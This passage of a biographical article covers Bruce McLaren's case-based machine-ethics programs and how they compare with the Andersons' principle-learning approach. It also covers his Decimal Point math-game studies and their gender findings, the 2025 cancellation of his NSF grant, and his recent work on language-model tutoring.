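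Ross's theory has no procedure for deciding between conflicting duties, and the Andersons wanted a computer to find one. They gave it cases in which they believed ethicists agreed on the right action. The computer derived a general principle from these cases using inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules consistent with a set of examples. Their method was to test such a principle on further cases and refine it where necessary. They later put a principle found this way into Nao, a toddler-sized robot, which used it to decide how often to remind someone to take medicine and when to tell a doctor that the person hadn't.

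McLaren and the Andersons both started from cases that experts had decided. McLaren left users to reason from the cases themselves, whereas the Andersons turned theirs into a rule that produces a verdict.

The Andersons wanted a rule partly because a machine with an explicit principle can cite it to justify its behavior and apply it in situations its designers didn't anticipate. They also considered human judgment a poor standard because people favor themselves and those close to them. In Scientific American, they answered people who think ethics can't be computed by pointing to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who had treated ethical decisions as "moral arithmetic". But the Andersons rejected act utilitarianism as a complete theory because it can sacrifice one person's rights for a greater total good.

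The Andersons also held that casuistry alone is insufficient. They cited another participant in the 2005 symposium, Marcello Guarini, who had trained a neural network on cases of killing and letting die. The network gave plausible answers to new cases, but Guarini concluded that an agent also needs principles to revise its initial judgments. This is a fair objection to a system that contains only cases, but a weaker one to SIROCCO, which links cases to the provisions of a code.

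McLaren's caution is more persuasive when the description of a case is incomplete. His and Ashley's transcription of the hazardous-waste case, for example, omitted the engineer's wish to keep a good customer, so a verdict calculated from it would have ignored that motive. Such omissions matter less when a program lists similar cases, because the user still knows the whole story. The Andersons' numerical representation can also omit details, and they acknowledged doubts about whether such a simple representation would work in other domains.

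McLaren's approach, however, offers little help to a robot that looks after a patient. The robot can't respond to a missed dose by listing relevant precedents, and doing nothing is also a choice. The Andersons have the better case here, provided that the dilemma is as narrow as theirs. They accepted a similar limit themselves, arguing in 2015 that machines should make no decisions where ethicists have reached no consensus. If machines stay within that limit, the remaining disagreement is mostly about how often consensus exists and whether a few numbers can represent the cases it covers.

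### The CNN article

McLaren's clearest public statement about machines and ethical decisions appears in a CNN article, "Robots: Lifesavers or Terminators?", dated September 25, 2016. The University of Pittsburgh announced that CNN had quoted him for his dissertation work, but the copy republished by a local television station, WTKR (*Robots*, 2016), only paraphrases him. According to the article, he was worried about giving autonomy to armed drones, and about machines replacing human decision-makers on ethical questions when they should be advising them.

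The second worry is consistent with the design of both his programs. It also makes it less likely that he meant to endorse replacement in 2006, though ten years had passed and he could have changed his mind. The reporter gives none of his reasons, so it is unclear whether he opposed replacement in principle or just thought machines weren't good enough at ethics.

Others in the article were willing to let machines do more. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed "ethics bots" that would observe a person's behavior, infer the person's moral preferences, and impose them on the person's machines. Etzioni meant this to keep the owner in control, but the owner would no longer make each decision. Behavior is also an unreliable guide to moral views, since people often do things they think are wrong. SIROCCO's users have more to do, since they must read the precedents and make up their own minds.

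The article is less reliable about McLaren's programs. According to WTKR, he and the Andersons developed programs in the 1990s that could "morally outperform" the average person. The date looks wrong for the Andersons, because the earliest of their papers that Zhong and colleagues cite for such programs are from 2005 and 2006. The claim also doesn't fit McLaren's work, since neither of his programs decides what anyone should do, and both did worse in tests that compared them with people. Susan Anderson's comment to the reporter that "the bar isn't very high" is at least consistent with her published views.

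### McLaren's place in machine ethics

An online encyclopedia biography of McLaren claims that his doctoral research helped to found machine ethics. He did have working programs before almost anyone else, and he contributed to the symposium, the special issue and the book that established the field.

The idea of machine ethics is older than McLaren's programs. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in 1987. In 1991 James Gips discussed how one might build an ethical robot, for example by programming it with an ethical theory. The Andersons later did much of the organizing. They edited the proceedings of the 2005 symposium with Chris Armen, and then the 2011 book.

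McLaren is described in surveys as an early contributor. Zhong and colleagues cite his 2006 article when they describe the field as relatively new, and say it had developed mainly in the 15 years before their survey. They group the system in a 1999 paper by McLaren and Ashley with those guided by experts' examples, which are much less common in their survey than rule-based systems.

His programs are also hard to place in the field's usual categories. The philosopher James Moor, who spoke for many of the field's early members, distinguished machines that merely avoid unethical behavior from "explicit ethical agents". SIROCCO meets the definition given by Zhong and colleagues, which requires an explicit agent to represent ethical principles and use them to analyze information. It does not meet the Andersons' definition, which also requires the agent to work out the best action. Many researchers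 in machine ethics wanted to build agents that could do this, and McLaren's work gave them ideas about cases but no model of a machine that acts.

"Early contributor" is therefore a better description than "founder", unless a founder is just someone who published relevant work before the field's name was in common use. The same biography also calls him one of the field's most cited researchers, based on a Google Scholar list of people who chose "machine ethics" as a profile label. Such lists rank people by citations to all their work, so McLaren's position partly reflects his many publications on educational technology.

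*Case Repositories* (2023) proposes aligning AI systems through case-based reasoning, the method McLaren used, and draws on the same tradition of casuistry. It also notes that many modern scholars rejected casuistry because someone skilled in it can manipulate the argument. The same danger applies to any program that retrieves precedents and leaves the conclusion to its user, who can pick the convenient precedents. McLaren appears to have made no public statement since 2023 on AI safety, alignment or the ethics of language models.

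## Carnegie Mellon and educational technology, 2002 to 2026

Since joining Carnegie Mellon, McLaren has worked mainly on software that helps people learn. Ethics accounts for only a small part of his published work, which the University of Pittsburgh put at over 225 papers in 2026.

After his doctorate, he led research and development at OpenWebs Corporation, then joined Carnegie Mellon in 2002 as a systems scientist, a research position. He became an associate research professor in 2015 and a full professor in 2024. The University of Pittsburgh called him an associate research professor when it announced the CNN article. LearnLab's *People*, a staff list from a Carnegie Mellon group that studies learning, gives his current title. He also heads his own research group, the McLearn Lab.

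From 2006 to 2010 McLaren was also a visiting senior researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Saarbrücken. There he worked on software for online argument, which Carnegie Mellon describes as tools for moderating students' discussions. Unlike Truth-Teller, which constructed its own arguments, these programs looked for patterns in students' arguments so that a teacher could guide several discussions at once.

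He has also studied erroneous examples, which are worked solutions containing a mistake for the student to find and correct. According to *Adapterrex*, a grant record from the US government's Institute of Education Sciences, he received $1,302,928 between 2010 and 2013 to develop an intelligent tutoring system for middle-school mathematics that used such examples. His experiments suggested that studying mistakes can improve long-term learning.

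McLaren was president of the International Artificial Intelligence in Education Society from 2017 to 2019, as the Digital Futures profile *Bruce M. McLaren* confirms. During his presidency the society began holding its conference every year, and he co-chaired the 2019 meeting. He has twice won election to its executive committee, and his current term runs through 2027.

### Decimal Point

Decimal Point, a browser game that teaches decimals to fifth and sixth graders, best represents this work. McLaren developed it with Jodi Forlizzi, Deanne Adams and Richard Mayer. Many children read the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, so they think 5.413 is larger than 5.75 because 413 is larger than 75. Some people keep such misconceptions into adulthood.

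Nguyen, Hou and colleagues, in *The Impact of Gender in Learning with Games* (2022), describe how the team designed the game. They compared more than 100 educational games for this age group, then tried out ideas with 32 middle-school students and settled on an amusement park. The park has 24 mini-games, each of which practices one of five skills:

- placing a decimal on a number line
- adding two decimals
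- continuing a sequence
- sorting decimals by size
- putting decimals into "less than" and "greater than" buckets

In Western Shooter, for example, the player shoots four objects in the order of the numbers on them. The program immediately shows whether the order is right and lets the player rearrange the numbers if it isn't. The player then answers a multiple-choice question about the idea behind the task, such as how 1.6452 compares with 1.29. Psychologists call this self-explanation, and many experiments have found that it leads to deeper learning. Wrong answers carry no penalty, but the player must answer correctly to move on. The original game has no points, levels or competition.

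McLaren and his colleagues compared the game with a plain tutoring program in a study published in 2017. By then, Mayer had found only five rigorous comparisons of mathematics games with more conventional teaching, and their combined effect was close to zero. The tutor had the same instructional content as the game but no story, fantasy setting or characters, so any advantage for the game had to come from those features and not from extra teaching.

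Richey and McLaren (2019) report in a slide presentation, *Decimal Point*, that the 153 students came from 11 classes in two schools. The researchers assigned whole classes at random, which put 70 students in the game group and 83 in the tutor group. Everyone took three equivalent 61-point tests, one beforehand, one immediately afterward and one a week later.

| Average gain over the first test, in points | Game | Tutor |
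|---|---|---|
| All students, immediate test | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| All students, delayed test | 8.6 | 5.9 |
| Low prior knowledge, immediate test | 11.9 | 4.4 |
| Low prior knowledge, delayed test | 13.6 | 6.2 |
| High prior knowledge, immediate test | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| High prior knowledge, delayed test | 5.4 | 5.6 |

The game group gained 2.8 points more than the tutor group on the immediate test and 2.7 more on the delayed one. Both differences were statistically significant and came almost entirely from students who had known little about decimals at the start. Students who knew more did as well with the tutor as with the game.

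Researchers usually express such differences as d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. In the 2017 article, d was 0.43 on the immediate test and 0.37 on the delayed one, while in the 2019 slides it was 0.68 and 0.59. The figures in the slides are adjusted for students' scores on the first test, which may explain the difference. The lower pair is safer to use. The slides also list the game's immediate effect as 0.59 for girls and 0.39 for boys, which could hardly combine to give 0.68.

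Students also enjoyed the game more. They rated it 3, the middle of a five-point scale, and the tutor 2, which is a large difference (d = 0.95).

The study's main weakness is that it assigned classes rather than individual students to each condition. Children in one class share a teacher and a timetable, so 11 classes provide less independent evidence than 153 individually assigned students would. If a few of the game classes happened to have better teachers, any resulting gains would appear to come from the game.

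### Girls, boys and a second game

The first study also suggested that the game helped girls more than boys. A week after the lessons, the game's advantage over the tutor was 0.71 for girls and 0.17 for boys. Girls learned less than boys with the tutor and slightly more with the game, though the latter difference was 0.12, which is hard to tell from zero in a group of 70.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four studies from 2015 to 2019, with 624 students altogether. In all four, boys tended to score higher on the first test and girls tended to learn more from the game. Girls also answered the self-explanation questions more carefully. In two of the studies, this care statistically accounted for some of the link between gender and learning.

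Four studies with the same result are much better evidence than one, but the cause is harder to establish. Only the first study included the plain tutor. The other three compared versions of the game, for example by letting some students choose which mini-games to play and when to stop. These three can show that girls gained more while playing, but not that the girls would have gained less from ordinary software. Girls also started with lower scores, and the students who benefited in the first study were those with low scores, so part of the apparent gender effect may be due to prior knowledge.

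McLaren's group considered two other explanations. Girls might like the amusement park more than boys did, or a game might make them less anxious about mathematics. To test these, the team built a second game, Ocean Adventure, with the same problems as Decimal Point in the same order. In it, a special agent fights pirates who plan to destroy the world with an atomic bomb. In an earlier survey, 74% of boys and 40% of girls had found the pirate story compelling.

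Stec, Richey and colleagues reported the results in *Using a Multi-Dimensional Model of Gender to Assess Learning* (2024). They analyzed data from 339 students, of whom 122 played Decimal Point, 90 played Ocean Adventure and 127 used the tutor. Contrary to the earlier findings, girls did not learn more than boys, and students learned no more from either game than from the tutor.

This study was larger than the one in 2017 and used the same kind of comparison. It makes two claims less secure than the 2017 study alone would suggest: that Decimal Point teaches better than conventional software, and that it teaches girls better than boys. It doesn't prove that the earlier result was a fluke, because the schools were different and the researchers left out another 79 students who hadn't finished all the materials.

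The study gave more support to the idea about anxiety. The researchers asked students whether they were boys or girls, and also gave them a 58-item questionnaire about jobs, activities and traits stereotypically associated with one gender. Students with more feminine-typed answers reported less anxiety, and less worry about how others would judge them, in both games than with the tutor. The story's only clear effect was that students with more masculine-typed answers felt a greater sense of mastery in the pirate game. A game that teaches no more than a tutor but makes some children less anxious could still be worth using, especially if those children go on to take more mathematics, but the researchers did not follow students long enough to find out whether they do.

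### The canceled grant

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded research on these questions since 2022. ECR Hub's *Investigating Gender Differences in Digital Learning Games with Educational Data Mining*, a public record of the project, describes a three-year plan. The researchers would first analyze how students played Decimal Point, then test whether their explanations held for Angle Jungle, a game that teaches fourth and fifth graders about angles in a different way. Finally, they would compare a version of Decimal Point that emphasized the mathematics with one that emphasized the fun. They expected about 1,950 students to take part.

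NSF ended the grant on April 18, 2025. At $1 million, it was the largest of the 17 grants that NSF canceled in Pennsylvania, according to Mahoning Matters' *Five research grants at Pitt are canceled, the highest number in Pennsylvania*. McLaren said that about 1,000 children had benefited by then and that NSF had approved a one-year extension a week earlier.

Woodcock (2025) reported in *Hundreds of STEM Grants Have Been Terminated* that McLaren had been preparing to repeat the research in schools that fall with a different mathematics game. This was probably Angle Jungle. His eventual aim was a "blueprint" for games that would help girls who were anxious about mathematics or found it difficult. Woodcock also wrote that early findings under the grant suggested girls were learning more than boys from Decimal Point. That agrees with the studies up to 2019 but conflicts with the one by Stec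 and colleagues, and the conflict is a good reason to run another study. A second game with different content would also have shown whether the earlier pattern was specific to Decimal Point.

NSF told researchers that the canceled projects "no longer align" with its priorities. On the day the grants ended, NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan published guidance that ruled out research with a narrow impact "limited to subgroups of people based on protected class or characteristics".

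McLaren told Mahoning Matters that the idea was "really just to lift up female students, so I guess that's 'woke'", and called the decision "awful". He also said the reviewers had "no idea about the science" and doubted that they had read more than the abstract. He was guessing, but he had some reason for suspicion. Woodcock reports that McLaren's project and many of the other canceled grants had appeared in an October 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz, which accused NSF of funding left-wing ideology.

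NSF's stated reason reflects McLaren's aim of helping girls in particular, but the project could also benefit boys. Boys used the same software in the same classrooms and made up half of the students in the study by Stec and colleagues. If a less intimidating presentation helps anxious students, it could help boys who are anxious about mathematics too.

The project was one of many. Woodcock cites a database of more than 1,000 canceled NSF grants, of which 417, worth over $322 million, were for research on science and mathematics education.

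### Language models and recent work

McLaren's more recent projects use large language models. At KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, he has worked with Olga Viberg on using them to support students' self-reflection, which means thinking about how they are learning and not just about the answer. The Digital Futures profile *Bruce M. McLaren* gives the dates of his stay there as scholar in residence as August 21 to September 8, 2025. It also mentions that he would return in April 2025, so the residence may have been in 2024. The profile describes planning meetings with people inside and outside the university, but no results.

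In July 2026, McLaren told the University of Pittsburgh about a project that sounds similar and may be connected. After a student solves a problem, a language model prompts the student, through a Socratic dialogue, to explain their reasoning and confront any misconceptions. McLaren finds this exciting because it combines decades of research on tutoring systems with generative AI.

It also builds naturally on the question at the end of each mini-game in Decimal Point. A multiple-choice question offers only prewritten explanations, and a student can guess the right one. A language model can respond to a student's own explanation, but it may accept a poor one or confuse a student who had understood. McLaren's group has studied part of this problem by evaluating ChatGPT's skill with decimals and its feedback in a learning game. ECR Hub lists the evaluation among the publications related to the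 canceled grant.

He also still works on more traditional tutors. A conference profile lists him as an author of a 2026 paper on working with community college teachers to design intelligent tutoring systems for cybersecurity training.

The rise of generative AI surprised him, because language processing had seemed for years to be "limping along", as he recalled in the July 2026 interview. He does not expect AI to cause the catastrophic job losses that he thinks most of the popular media predict. He thinks the harder problem is combining the fluency of the new systems with the rigor, transparency and reliability of older ones, such as the expert systems he built before he became a researcher in education.
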